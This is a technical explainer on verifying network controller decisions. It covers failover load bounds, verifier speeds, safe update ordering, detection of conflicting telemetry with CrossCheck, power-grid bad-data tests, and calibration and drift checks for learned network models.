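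Backup paths that routers choose for themselves also make verification harder, because each router can react only to the failures it detects locally, and several may shift their traffic to the same link. *How (Not) to Shoot in Your Foot with SDN Local Fast Failover* (2013) proves a lower bound for a network in which every node starts with a direct link to the destination. For any local scheme that keeps all nodes connected through φ link failures, some set of failures puts a load of at least √φ on one link. With nine failures, at least three nodes' worth of traffic would share a link in the worst case, even if many other links were still working. A check of the next failure therefore has to model both the routers' own responses and the controller's.

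### How long verification takes

Kazemian and colleagues tested header space analysis on Stanford University's 16-router backbone. Khurshid and colleagues simulated 172 routers and replayed 90,000 real routing updates. Batfish can now handle much larger networks. *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) reports that new techniques made Batfish about a thousand times faster.

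Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever (2026) report the most recent measurements in *Self-evolving network verifiers*. They had AI coding agents extend a verifier to routing features it did not support, then measured how long it took to prove that traffic still arrives after any single link failure.

| Tool | Network | Check | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Header space analysis | 16 routers | Reachability between two subnets | 13 seconds |
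| Header space analysis | 16 routers | All forwarding loops | Under 10 minutes |
| VeriFlow | 172 simulated routers | Loops and lost traffic after one rule change | 0.38 milliseconds on average, 159.2 at most |
| VeriFlow | 172 simulated routers | The same after one link failure | 1.15 seconds on average, 4.05 at most |
| Batfish | Thousands of devices | Analysis of the network's configurations | Minutes |
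| Verifier extended by AI agents | 18 routers | Reachability under every single-link failure | 0.16 seconds with one model, over 20 minutes with another |

VeriFlow is fast because most changes are small. In the simulation, 94.5% of updates affected a single equivalence class. Link failures take longer to check because they affect many classes at once. For two thirds of the links that Khurshid and colleagues removed, the removal affected more than 1,000 classes. For changes this large, VeriFlow may have to let the new rules through and check them afterwards. A controller behind a confirmation gate doesn't need this exception, because its proposal has to wait for an operator anyway.

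At the average speed, VeriFlow would need a little over seven minutes to test the loss of each of the 381 links in turn, and about 23 hours to test all 72,390 possible pairs. These tests would also use the forwarding tables from before the failure, whereas real routers would start to calculate new ones.

Symbolic verifiers write the routing rules as logical formulas, treat the condition of each link as an unknown, and use a solver to search for any combination of failures that would break the property. This avoids checking the cases one by one, but the running time is sensitive to how engineers write the formulas. The two models of the 18-router network gave the same answers, but one considered far more paths between parts of the network than could exist. After a general instruction to make it scale, the AI agent cut that model's running time from over 20 minutes to 0.4 seconds.

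Another way to save time is to model less of the network. *Fine-grained Distributed Data Plane Verification with Intent-based Slicing* (Chou, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) presents Scylla, a verifier that builds a small model, or slice, for each group of properties, with only the rules needed to check them. The amount of work then depends on the size of the slices rather than the whole network, and many computers can share it.

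A verifier has to collect the state of the network before it can analyse it, and both steps take time. *Real Time Network Policy Checking Using Header Space Analysis*, by Kazemian, Chang and colleagues, gives these two delays as the reason earlier checkers could not work in real time. During a hold, a check that takes minutes does no harm by itself, but its result describes the network as it was when collection began, and links may have failed since.

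### Safe steps into a safe state

A rollback can start and end in safe states but break an invariant in between. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) describes finding a new configuration as only part of the problem, and deploying it without temporary violations as the real challenge.

Suppose the last known good configuration of the four-router network has the two traffic streams on opposite paths, with the 60 Gb/s stream through C and the 50 Gb/s stream through B. Both the present state and the target pass the capacity check. But moving either stream first puts 110 Gb/s on one path, so no order of two whole moves is safe. Splitting the larger stream solves the problem:

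| Step | Path through B | Path through C |
|---|---|---|
| Present state | 60 Gb/s | 50 Gb/s |
| Move 40 Gb/s of the larger stream to C | 20 Gb/s | 90 Gb/s |
| Move the whole smaller stream to B | 70 Gb/s | 40 Gb/s |
| Move the remaining 20 Gb/s of the larger stream to C | 50 Gb/s | 60 Gb/s |

The order of updates can also determine whether packets loop. Suppose engineers want to take link C–D out of use when traffic is light enough for either path to carry all of it. Router C must then send its traffic for D back through A and B. If C is updated first, while A still sends some traffic for D to C, packets bounce between A and C. Updating A first, so that it sends all traffic for D through B, prevents this.

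If ten routers can apply their updates in any order, the network can pass through any of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations of old and new settings. If the controller waits for each router to confirm its update before instructing the next, the change takes longer, but there are only 11 states to check, including the first and last.

When a controller updates forwarding rules, it can install the new rules beside the old ones and have edge routers mark each packet with the version to use. Each packet then follows only one version, so if neither version contains a loop, the update cannot create one. Links can still overload during the switch, and the routers need enough memory for both sets of rules.

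A hold normally avoids all of this. But if the trigger fires halfway through a change, the hold keeps the network in a partly changed state, which engineers need to verify.

### Can the operator still get in?

An operator must be able to reach a router to take it out of the safe state. A verifier can treat this as another reachability invariant, between the operator's computer and the router's management address. It has to test both directions, since a login fails if the replies get lost.

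In the four-router network, suppose the operator's computer is connected to D, and A's replies take the same path as the 60 Gb/s of traffic. If the A–B link is down, the replies are lost too. The hold then keeps router A in a state that the operator cannot change over the network.

A login can fail even when packets get through, because it may also need a name server, an authentication server and enough free capacity. Google's engineers lacked that capacity during the 2019 outage. Logging in tests all of these together, but only for the present state. A separate management network gives better protection, provided it doesn't depend on the links or servers that have failed.

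### When the verifier has the wrong data

Whether a verifier finds a fault on link A–B depends on the network map it receives. If the map lists the link as up, Γ carries packets from A to B and the reachability check passes. If the map lists it as down, Γ returns nothing and the verifier reports that the 60 Gb/s never arrives. Both calculations are correct for the map they use, but only the one whose map shows the link's actual state describes the real network.

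While the contradiction remains unresolved, engineers can still run the verifier on both maps and rely on any property that holds on both. The network has no loops whether or not A–B is up, but traffic reaches D on only one of the maps, so they can't rely on its delivery. This method works only if the remaining inputs are right, and it doesn't identify which measurement is wrong.

Bilal and colleagues explain that a correct verifier guarantees only that an approved change satisfies the properties it checked, in the network it modelled. This guarantee does not cover parts of the network outside the model, outdated evidence, bugs in the verifier, or a device that fails to carry out the change. Zhang and colleagues add that a network map may be reliable only for a certain period or part of the network. A record that omits these limits can make an outdated map look current.

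The model of the routers can be wrong as well. When Protogeros and colleagues had AI agents add a routing feature called route reflection, the agents first followed the published standard. They tested their work against Batfish's model of FRRouting, an open-source routing program, and that model compared two properties of competing routes in the opposite order. A verifier that followed the standard could therefore have predicted a different route. The agents corrected their models until they passed all 600 tests, but errors may remain in untested cases. According to the same paper, the Chinese technology company Alibaba continuously compares its verifier, Hoyan, with its live long-distance network.

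Test packets can check a link independently of the suspect counter or status report. In the four-router network, an engineer can send packets from A directly across A–B and have B record what arrives. If they arrive, the link is carrying traffic in that direction, even if the status report shows it as down. If none arrive, the link may be down, or a filter at B may have discarded them. The engineer should repeat the test from B to A, because a link can fail in only one direction.

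One successful packet is evidence only about packets that the devices treat the same way. Sending one packet from each of VeriFlow's equivalence classes may be a practical way to widen the test. Even then, a few small packets cannot show whether a link has room for another 60 Gb/s.

### Why a digital twin's prediction is not permission

A digital twin is a virtual copy of a network that receives updates from the real one. Engineers can try a change on the twin before making it on the real network. *Aether* (2026) combines a digital twin with a comparison of the network before and after a change, to check that the change has only the expected, local effects. If a proposal should move one traffic stream from B to C, the comparison should show a new path for that stream and no other differences.

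Belter and Głąbowski point out that a twin can predict what an action is likely to do but cannot, on its own, determine whether the action should go ahead under present conditions. Bilal and colleagues define a gate that takes the proposed action, the evidence (of which a twin's prediction is only one part), the operator's policy and the invariants, and returns either "allow" or "deny".

The prediction also depends on the twin matching the real network. Zhang and colleagues warn that a mismatch can give a false sense of reliability. They suggest replaying past incidents and introducing faults in a test environment to check whether the system detects incorrect data before it affects a proposal.

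Suppose the twin of the four-router network receives a report that A–B is down. Whether or not the report is true, the twin predicts that moving the 60 Gb/s of traffic to the path through C would reduce the loss. Even if the report is true, this prediction doesn't determine whether customers on the path through C should bear part of that loss.

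## How does a controller detect conflicting telemetry?

A controller detects conflicting telemetry by comparing measurements that should agree and checking whether they differ by more than normal measurement noise. Many measurements in a network can be compared this way, because the routers at both ends of a link count the same traffic, and traffic that enters a router should also leave it. In the four-router network, software can easily detect the contradiction about link A–B by comparing the status report with the traffic counters. Many faults are even easier to detect, but the most damaging ones can be much harder.

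### Missing, late, impossible and contradictory measurements

| Fault | Example in the four-router network | How software can notice it |
|---|---|---|
| **Missing** | Router C sends no counter readings | A reading is due and has not arrived |
| **Late** | The 60 Gb/s reading for A–B dates from before the link failed | The timestamp is too old |
| **Impossible** | A counter shows 130 Gb/s on a 100 Gb/s link | The value breaks a fixed limit |
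| **Contradictory** | A–B is "down" but carries 60 Gb/s | Two current measurements cannot both be true |
| **Plausible but false** | The controller's map omits the path through C | Only a comparison with independent measurements shows it |

If software fills a gap in telemetry with a zero, it turns a missing reading into a false one. If it ignores timestamps, a late reading seems to contradict a newer one, even though both were correct when the routers took them. The controller should therefore check the age of its readings before comparing them.

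*The Case for Validating Inputs in Software-Defined WANs* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) describes router bugs at a large cloud provider. Some delayed telemetry or produced malformed replies, and others changed a value's format from text to a number. One bug made routers send certain messages twice, and one of the two copies, at random, reported that no packets had arrived. The control software treated the affected ports as faulty and stopped using them, though they worked. All these bugs got through extensive testing before release.

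Operators catch impossible values with static checks, which compare an input with fixed limits. A typical check rejects a network map with more routers than the network has. Some static checks also use past readings and outages to flag unlikely values, but an unlikely value can be correct. If a disaster disables many routers at once, a check that discards the accurate but unlikely map leaves the controller sending traffic to routers that no longer work.

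### Why a plausible but false input is the hardest case

Suppose the controller's map of the four-router network omits router C, even though C is working. The controller would send all 110 Gb/s through B, where at least 10 Gb/s would not fit, and leave the path through C empty. It can't detect the error from the map alone, because the map breaks no limit and would be correct if engineers had taken C out of service. Comparing the map with earlier ones doesn't settle the matter either, since real networks do lose routers.

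*CrossCheck* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at UC Berkeley, Google and the Technion, examines how often incorrect controller inputs cause outages. It uses the reports that engineers wrote after every major outage of one large cloud network between 2019 and 2024. The network was a wide area network (WAN), which connects distant data centres, and it used software-defined networking (SDN), in which a central controller chooses the paths that traffic takes. Incorrect controller inputs were the most common root cause and accounted for over a third of the outages.

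The paper gives the share but not the number of outages. It also covers only one operator, although engineers at other cloud providers told the researchers informally that they had the same problem. An earlier study of more than 100 outages at Google did not find incorrect inputs to be the leading cause. Krentsel and colleagues suggest this may be because that study is nearly a decade old and also covered networks without a central controller.

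In one of the outages, engineers had updated some of the regional programs that collect link measurements and combine them into a map. The update contained a timing bug, so the programs sometimes sent their maps before all the routers had replied. Another program joined the regional maps into a global one that lacked about a third of the available capacity. The controller could not fit all the traffic into the capacity shown on the map, which led to congestion and limits on how much customers could send.

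The static checks tested only that neither the map nor any region was empty. The incomplete map passed because every region still had some capacity. The controller calculated paths correctly from the map it received, so a verifier using that map would have accepted them.

### What CrossCheck measures

CrossCheck is software that compares a WAN controller's inputs with measurements taken directly from the routers. The two main inputs are the topology, which is a map of the links and their capacities, and the demand matrix *D*, in which each entry *D*ᵢⱼ is the rate of traffic that enters the network at router *i* and leaves at router *j*. In the four-router network, the entry for traffic from router A to router D should be 110 Gb/s. In the network that Krentsel and colleagues studied, the demand figures come from the hosts that send the traffic, so they can be wrong even when every router works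 properly.

For each direction of each link, CrossCheck collects or calculates seven values:

| Value | Symbol | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Physical status, such as whether light is arriving | *p*₁, *p*₂ | The router at each end |
| Heartbeat status, from small messages that neighbours exchange to test the link | *h*₁, *h*₂ | The router at each end |
| Traffic sent | *s* | Counter at the sending end |
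| Traffic received | *r* | Counter at the receiving end |
| Load implied by the demand matrix | *d* | The matrix, combined with the routers' forwarding tables |

The controller also uses the physical statuses in its topology, and *d* depends on its demand matrix. It doesn't use the other four values as inputs, so they provide independent evidence. They also come from different components inside a router. In five years of major outages, Krentsel and colleagues found no case in which bugs affected two of the three types of source (status indicators, counters and forwarding tables) at the same time.

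CrossCheck has its own database and does not use the programs that prepare the controller's inputs. If it used them, the timing bug that removed a third of the capacity from the controller's map could have removed it from CrossCheck's measurements too. The repair and validation code is only about 350 lines long, so it is likely to contain fewer bugs.

### Flow conservation

Traffic doesn't appear or vanish on its way through a network, apart from packets that a router drops. This principle, flow conservation, gives three of the four rules that CrossCheck uses. Krentsel and colleagues measured how closely a production WAN followed each rule over two weeks:

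| Rule | Formula | Measured agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both ends agree on a link's status | *p*₁ = *p*₂ = *h*₁ = *h*₂ | 99.98% of reports |
| Traffic sent equals traffic received | *s* = *r* | Within 4% on 95% of links |
| Traffic into a router equals traffic out of it | Σ *r* (incoming links) = Σ *s* (outgoing links) | Within 0.21% at 95% of routers |
| The load implied by demand equals the measured load | *d* = *s* = *r* | Within 5.6% on 75% of links and 15.3% on 95% |

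Healthy networks break these rules slightly because routers do not read their counters at the same moment, and some packets are in transit or lost. The demand rule is the loosest, mainly because paths can change while CrossCheck is collecting them. Krentsel and colleagues also found that loads calculated from demand were consistently 2% too low because some routers counted packet headers and the demand figures excluded them.

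A trigger that fired on every contradiction would fire too often to be useful. The WAN has on the order of 1,000 links. If the ends of a link disagree about its status 0.02% of the time, about one in five checks of the whole network would find a disagreement. Checking every five minutes would find about 58 disagreements a day, though some would be the same one lasting through several checks. The two counters would also differ by more than 4% on about 50 links at any time.

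### How CrossCheck repairs the measurements

Before it judges the controller's inputs, CrossCheck works out the most likely load on each link. It treats two values as equal if they are within 5% of each other, and proceeds as follows:

1. For each link, it takes *s*, *r* and *d* as three estimates of the load and gives each a weight of 1.
2. It calculates another estimate at each end of the link by applying flow conservation to that router. The router's other links also have up to three possible values each, and five such links would give 3⁵, or 243, combinations. CrossCheck instead picks one value per link at random, calculates the result, and repeats this 20 times. The most common result becomes the router's estimate, and its weight is the share of the 20 rounds that produced it.
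3. It groups estimates that agree and adds up their weights. The heaviest group gives the provisional load.
4. It finalises only the link with the highest total weight, then repeats the process with that load fixed until every link has a final load, *f*.

Suppose the link A–B is working, but A's counter for traffic sent to B wrongly reads zero. B's counter shows 60 Gb/s received, and the demand matrix also implies 60. At router A, 110 Gb/s enters and 50 leaves for C, so 60 must leave for B. Router B sends 60 to D, so it must have received 60. These four estimates outweigh A's counter by 4 to 1, so CrossCheck corrects the reading to 60.

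If both counters on A–B read zero, the other three estimates still outweigh them 3 to 2. Krentsel and colleagues prove that CrossCheck can repair any counter errors confined to one link if the demand and path data are correct and measurement noise stays within the threshold.

CrossCheck uses the demand matrix to help establish the load, even though it then tests that same matrix. The load estimate from the matrix, *d*, does not depend on the counters, so it can outvote them when a bug affects both ends of a link. Krentsel and colleagues tested this on data from GÉANT, a European research network, after corrupting 30% of the counters. Without repair, CrossCheck wrongly rejected over 90% of correct inputs. Full repair cut this to under 2%, and the vote from *d* made the largest difference.

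### How CrossCheck tells faulty telemetry from a faulty input

A broken counter disturbs the comparison only near one router, while an incorrect demand entry disturbs it on every link that the traffic is supposed to cross. CrossCheck uses this difference to decide which is at fault. It applies two tests to the repaired loads:

- A link passes if *f* and *d* differ by no more than τ.
- The demand matrix passes if the share of links that pass is greater than Γ.

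CrossCheck sets both thresholds using data from a calibration period in which an operator has confirmed that the network is healthy. It sets τ at the 75th percentile of the differences in that period, so about a quarter of links fail the check even when nothing is wrong. It sets Γ just below the lowest share of passing links during calibration. On the WAN in the study, two weeks of calibration gave τ = 5.588% and Γ = 71.4%. A fault that lasted through the whole calibration would presumably become part of the baseline.

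The four-router network has six links, made up of four internal links, one where traffic enters at A and one where it leaves at D. If two counters are faulty and the repair process leaves one link with the wrong load, five of the six links (83%) still pass, so CrossCheck accepts the demand matrix under these thresholds. If the counters are right but the matrix gives 55 Gb/s from A to D instead of 110, the implied load is half the measured load on all six links. None pass, and CrossCheck rejects the matrix.

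For topology, CrossCheck takes a majority vote of five signals: *p*₁, *p*₂, *h*₁, *h*₂ and whether *f* is above zero. This can resolve the contradiction about link A–B. The vote is 4 to 1 that the link is up if A's physical status is the only false signal, and 4 to 1 that it is down if the link is down and only the counters are out of date. In Krentsel and colleagues' evaluation, the vote resolved the rare status disagreements and detected every incorrect topology in their outage records.

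The vote is less reliable after the controller has acted on a false report. If the controller moves the 60 Gb/s off a healthy link A–B, almost no traffic remains to show that the link works. A software fault that corrupts both of A's status signals could then produce a 3-to-2 vote that the link is down. A hold preserves this evidence by leaving the traffic in place.

### Four weeks beside a live network

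Krentsel and colleagues ran CrossCheck for four weeks as a shadow system, which receives live data but has no influence on the network. They identify the network as Google's WAN in the slides for their conference talk. CrossCheck raised no false alarms and detected the one incorrect input known to have occurred. A new software release had counted demand twice, which doubled every figure in a copy of the demand database. The static checks missed the error, which lasted most of three days before someone noticed it.

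The live controller did not use that copy, although some less important capacity-planning systems did. The incident therefore shows that CrossCheck can find a real error, but not that it prevented an outage. The error was also easy to detect because it doubled every entry, a far larger change than the 5% errors in the simulations. One success in one attempt is very little evidence of the detection rate, since even a system that caught only 5% of errors would have a one-in-20 chance of the same result. The trial also would not have recorded an error that both CrossCheck and everyone else missed.

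The researchers also tested CrossCheck on records of a past outage. A service that takes unhealthy links out of use had removed every healthy link at one router, and CrossCheck identified those links as healthy. The result is useful evidence about topology errors, although the researchers knew about the outage beforehand.

Even in full operation, CrossCheck would only alert operators, not block the controller. A check takes less than 10 seconds, while the controller makes decisions every few minutes. Krentsel and colleagues suggest running the check while the controller calculates new paths and reading the result before the controller acts. Engineers would have to modify the controller to make it hold when the check fails.

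In their 2024 paper, Krentsel and colleagues let operators choose between alerting an engineer and temporarily returning to the last accepted input. Returning to an old input does not fully hold the network in place, because a controller that combines an old topology with current demand may still calculate new paths and move traffic.

CrossCheck's prototype also has to return "correct" or "incorrect" every time, though Krentsel and colleagues say it could easily be extended to abstain when too many measurements are missing or corrupt. A fail-safe controller needs a validator that can abstain, and should treat an abstention as a reason to hold off on changes. Otherwise it would keep changing the network based on unverified inputs.

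### Simulated errors

The simulations covered many more errors than the live trial. Krentsel and colleagues used 2,000 snapshots of traffic on Google's WAN, taken over four weeks in spring 2025, and 4,000 each from GÉANT and the 12-router research network Abilene. They added noise to match the live measurements and then corrupted the inputs or the telemetry.

| What the researchers corrupted | Result |
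|---|---|
| Demand, with 2–3% of the total removed | CrossCheck detected 74% of cases |
| Demand, with at least 5% of the total removed | It detected all cases |
| Counters set to zero | No false alarms with up to 30% of counters corrupted |
| Counters set to zero or scaled down, at random or across whole routers | No false alarms on Google's WAN with up to 25% corrupted |
| Routers that reported no forwarding tables | No false alarms until more than 4% of routers were affected |

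The tolerance of 30% applies to one type of counter fault. The conference slides give the more cautious figure of about 25%. CrossCheck is more vulnerable to problems with forwarding tables because it needs them to calculate *d*, so one missing table can affect the expected load on many links. Krentsel and colleagues recommend skipping validation in such cases.

Demand errors were also harder to detect when the researchers raised some entries and lowered others, keeping total demand about the same. CrossCheck did almost as well on Google's WAN but worse on Abilene, where the changes often cancelled out on shared links. In a worst-case topology test on GÉANT, faulty routers reported all their links as down and all their counters as zero. With over a quarter of routers faulty, CrossCheck corrected about two thirds of the false link states.

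The researchers generated all these errors using rules they chose. Real bugs may not follow such rules. In some of the recorded outages, one fault affected many readings together, as when the map was missing a third of its capacity.

### Why false alarms decide whether the check is useful

A controller that makes a decision every five minutes makes 288 a day. If the check wrongly rejects 1% of correct inputs, it raises about three false alarms a day. Over the four-week trial, which contained one real incident, such a check would have raised about 81 false alarms and at most one true alarm.

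In a fail-safe design, a false alarm also stops the controller. If an operator takes 20 minutes to investigate each one and release the hold, three false alarms a day leave the network without automatic control for an hour. Operators could make the check less sensitive, but it would then miss more real errors.

The trial had no false alarms, which is encouraging, but it lasted only four weeks. At the usual 95% confidence level, that result is consistent with a true rate of up to about one false alarm every nine days, which would still be far better than three a day.

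Krentsel and colleagues prove that the error rate falls quickly as the network grows, if the links behave independently. Let *p* be the probability that a link passes when the demand matrix is correct, and *n* the number of links. Then

false-alarm rate ≤ e^(−*n* × *K*), where *K* = Γ ln(Γ/*p*) + (1 − Γ) ln((1 − Γ)/(1 − *p*)).

With *p* at about 0.75 and Γ at 0.714, *K* is about 0.0034. For 5,000 links, the formula gives a false-alarm rate below one in ten million. For 1,000 links, it gives only an upper bound of about 3.5%, or ten false alarms a day. The true rate may be much lower, but the trial is better evidence for a network of that size. Links that carry the same traffic are also not independent, which further weakens the guarantee.

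The trade-off between false alarms and missed errors is harsher for small networks. Krentsel and colleagues calculated that if engineers set Γ to allow at most one false alarm in a million checks, or about one every ten years, the check would miss a larger share of real errors in small networks, because they have fewer links on which an error could show up.

### Bad-data detection in power grids

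Power-grid operators use a similar check. They cannot measure everything in a grid directly, so software estimates its state, mainly the voltages, from meter readings. It then calculates what each meter should have shown if the estimate were right. The difference between the actual and the calculated reading is the residual, *r*ᵢ. As *PowerFDNet* (2022) explains, the software divides each residual by the meter's normal error, σᵢ, and adds the squares:

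Σ (*r*ᵢ/σᵢ)².

If the sum exceeds a threshold, at least some of the readings are probably wrong. The threshold comes from the chi-squared distribution, which describes how large the sum would normally be if the meters had only random errors. *Smart False Data Injection attacks against State Estimation in Power Grid* (2018) describes a related test that looks at the largest scaled residual.

For example, suppose the four counters on the path through B read 60, 60, 60 and 54 Gb/s, each with a normal error of 1 Gb/s. The best single estimate is their average, 58.5. The residuals are 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and −4.5, and their squares add up to 27. For four readings and one unknown, the threshold at a 5% false-alarm rate is 7.8, so the readings fail the test. The largest residual suggests that the last counter is wrong.

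Averaging works better for small errors than for the zeros that router bugs produce. If the last counter read zero, the average would fall to 45, a load that none of the counters shows, while CrossCheck's vote would stay at 60. The grid test lets operators choose its false-alarm rate directly if they know each meter's normal error, but a 5% rate would give a network controller about 14 false alarms a day.

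### Measurements that agree and are still false

Every check of this type looks for disagreement, so it can miss false measurements that agree with one another. In *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, Xiao and Weng (2026) show that residual-based tests on power grids may not distinguish falsified readings from genuine ones if the falsified readings still obey the laws of power flow. This can happen even if the attacker lacks a detailed model of the grid.

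Networks have the same weakness, and a bug can expose it without an attacker. Krentsel and colleagues give an example with two traffic streams of equal size, one from sender 1 to receiver 1 and the other from sender 2 to receiver 2. If a bug swaps the receivers in the demand matrix, each sender still sends the same amount and each receiver still receives the same amount. Every link counter matches the false matrix exactly, so comparing counters with demand cannot reveal the error.

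A shared fault can also make the measurements themselves agree. If one program collected readings from all four routers, froze, and kept sending the old values with new timestamps, link A–B would still appear to carry 60 Gb/s after it had failed, and the counters, statuses and demand would all match. A test packet sent across the link could expose the fault, as long as its result did not pass through the same program.

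Some inputs have no physical measurement to compare with. Operators mark a router as "drained" when they want traffic to avoid it, often for maintenance. The router may still be able to carry traffic, so working links don't show that the mark is wrong. In the 2024 paper, Krentsel and colleagues suggest recording a reason with each drain. If the reason is a faulty connection to a neighbour, software can test that connection. If it is planned maintenance, the controller would have to check the maintenance schedule or ask an operator.

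## How does a controller detect that its model has become unreliable?

A controller can detect an unreliable model by comparing the model's past answers with what turned out to be true, checking whether current conditions resemble its training data, or testing whether several versions of the model agree. These checks are necessary even when the telemetry is correct. In the four-router network, a model trained on data from older equipment could attribute a fault in router C to link A–B even if every counter is accurate.

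Suppose the model reads the alarms and reports that link A–B has failed, with 95% confidence. Engineers use the word "confidence" for three different quantities:

| Quantity | Example | How engineers obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| **The score the model reports** | 95% | Read it from the output |
| **How often answers with that score are right** | 70 of the last 100 | Compare past answers with confirmed causes |
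| **Similarity to the training data** | Low, because the routers run newer software | Compare present inputs with training inputs |

A model can output 95% confidence for inputs unlike any in its training data, and its predictions for such inputs can also be correct. *The Agentic Network* (Kinney, 2026) reports that the equipment maker Cisco counts "confidence scoring" among the foundations of trust in autonomous networks. A carrier would need to know which of the three quantities such a score represents.

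### How 95% can come to mean 70%

A model is calibrated if its scores match its accuracy, so that 95% of the answers it scores at 95% are right. Let *C* be the score, and let *Z* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) defines perfect calibration as

Pr(*Z* = 1 | *C*) = *C*.

Engineers can use two measures to compare a model's confidence with its accuracy. For the expected calibration error (ECE), they group answers with similar confidence scores, find the gap between the average score and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. The Brier score is the average of (*C* − *Z*)² over all answers, where *C* is the confidence score and *Z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both.

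In an illustrative case, a model makes 1,000 diagnoses, each with 95% confidence, and gets 950 right. The carrier then installs new software on half its routers, which changes the alarms that some faults produce. In the next 1,000 cases, the model's confidence is still 95% for every diagnosis, but it gets 475 of 500 right on the old software and only 225 of 500 on the new.

| | Before the update | After the update |
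|---|---|---|
| **Reported score** | 95% | 95% |
| **Right answers** | 950 of 1,000 | 700 of 1,000 |
| **ECE** | 0 | 0.25 |
| **Brier score** | 0.0475 | 0.2725 |

A controller can detect that its model has become less accurate by checking diagnoses against confirmed outcomes, but not from the model's scores alone. Suppose the controller raises an alarm when at least four of the last 20 diagnoses scored at 95% were wrong. If the model is still right 95% of the time, the chance of a false alarm is 1.6% per batch of 20. If its accuracy has fallen to 70%, the chance of detection is 89%. But engineers may need weeks to confirm the causes of 20 faults.

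Engineers can also correct the scores. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists several methods, including temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw outputs by a constant before converting them into probabilities. With two possible causes, a constant of about 3.5 lowers a score of 95% to 70%. That matches the model's new average accuracy, but the model is right 95% of the time on the old software and 45% on the new, and diagnoses for both now get the same score. The ECE returns to zero, but operators still cannot use the score to decide which diagnoses to doubt. A useful score also has to discriminate, meaning that right answers should tend to score higher than wrong ones.

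### Why a network model goes out of date

Engineers call a change between training and use "drift". *A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks* (2025) distinguishes covariate shift, in which the inputs change but their relation to the right answer does not, from concept shift, in which that relation changes. If traffic doubles during a football match but congestion has its usual causes, that is covariate shift. If a software update makes routers also send the "link down" alarm during restarts, that is concept shift, because the same alarm now has a different likely cause. Comparing inputs can detect the unusual traffic but may miss the change in the alarm's meaning, which can be detected only by checking outcomes.

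Drift can steadily degrade a model that identifies applications from encrypted traffic. *Drift-oriented Self-evolving Encrypted Traffic Application Classification for Actual Network Environment* (2025) found that applications were constantly changing at the border of a provincial backbone network, so a trained classifier kept getting worse. *The Colossus with Feet of Clay* (2026) adds that a new protocol can alter traffic even when the applications, users and measurement points stay the same.

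Testing can hide this decline. If researchers shuffle old and new traffic before splitting it into training and test data, the model trains on traffic from the same period it is tested on. *SEROA* (2026) cites evaluations in which these random splits substantially overestimated accuracy on later traffic. Carriers should therefore measure calibration on data collected after the training data.

AI agents are harder still to monitor. Their drift seldom produces a failure event, and current methods analyse it only afterwards, according to *Problem Statement for Observability, Intervention and Control (I&C) in Multi-Agent Autonomous Networks* (Wu, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force. OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for recording what software does, has no built-in way to record an agent's internal confidence.

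### Switching away from an uncertain model

A controller that cannot wait for outcomes must detect that its model is unreliable while it is running. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020) introduced a method for networked systems in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that switches from a learned policy to a simpler one when decisions become uncertain. They tested it on video streaming, where the viewer's software chooses the picture quality of each segment of about four seconds.

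The learned policy was Pensieve, a program trained by reinforcement learning. The fallback was Buffer-Based, a simple rule that had performed well under many network conditions. Rotman and colleagues compared three warning signals:

| Signal | What it measures | Training time | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Novelty detection** | Whether recent download speeds resemble the training data | Under 8 seconds | 0.5 milliseconds |
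| **Policy disagreement** | How much five trained policies differ on what to do next | About 8 hours per policy | 3 milliseconds |
| **Value disagreement** | How much five estimates of future video quality differ | About 4 hours per estimate | 4 milliseconds |

To detect novelty, the software calculates the mean and standard deviation of the ten most recent download speeds. It feeds the last five of these pairs, or 30 for artificial data, to a detector that has learned a boundary around the training data. A sample outside the boundary counts as a warning, and after three consecutive warnings Buffer-Based takes over.

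The five policies learn from the same data but start from different random values, as do the five value estimates. At each step, the software discards the two outputs furthest from the average and measures disagreement among the other three by their distance from their own average. For policies, distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The software switches when the variance of this disagreement over the last five steps stays above a threshold for a set number of consecutive steps.

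### What the streaming experiments found

Rotman and colleagues used recorded speeds from a 3G network in Norway and a 4G network in Belgium, plus four sets of artificial speeds. Training on each set and testing on each gave six matched pairs and 30 mismatched ones. They scored each video of *N* segments as

Σ *R*ₙ − μ Σ *T*ₙ − Σ |*R*ₙ₊₁ − *R*ₙ|,

where *R*ₙ is the data rate of segment *n*, a stand-in for picture quality, *T*ₙ is the time the video froze while loading it, and μ sets the penalty for freezing. The last term penalises sudden changes in quality.

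When the conditions matched, Pensieve beat Buffer-Based on all six sets. The three protected versions scored between the two because they sometimes switched away from Pensieve when it was still the better choice. Rotman and colleagues had set the thresholds so that all three versions lost the same amount of quality under matched conditions, which allowed them to be compared fairly under mismatched ones.

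In the mismatched tests, Pensieve usually did worse than Buffer-Based, and sometimes worse than choosing the quality at random. All three signals improved its average, median and worst results. Novelty detection had the best average and the best worst case, while value disagreement produced the highest individual scores. With policy disagreement, the average was still below that of random choice.

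Rotman and colleagues suspect that the five policies had learned different but equally good strategies. The policies would then disagree even in familiar conditions, so the threshold would have to be higher, which would make real problems harder to detect. Routing could easily have the same problem. When traffic is light in the four-router network, one policy may prefer the path through B and another the path through C, although both work.

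These results are preliminary and cover one learned policy in one application. They also depend on a good automatic fallback, since the software switches to Buffer-Based rather than holding or calling a human. A video player has to choose a quality for every segment, but a network controller could use the same signals to trigger a hold and escalate the case. The experiments did not test that response.

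### How many warnings should a controller wait for?

Requiring repeated warnings reduces false alarms but delays the response. If each decision in familiar conditions had an independent 10% chance of a false warning, the chance of three in a row would be 0.1%. In practice, successive warnings are seldom independent. Rotman and colleagues' samples overlap, so one burst of unusual speeds can affect several of them.

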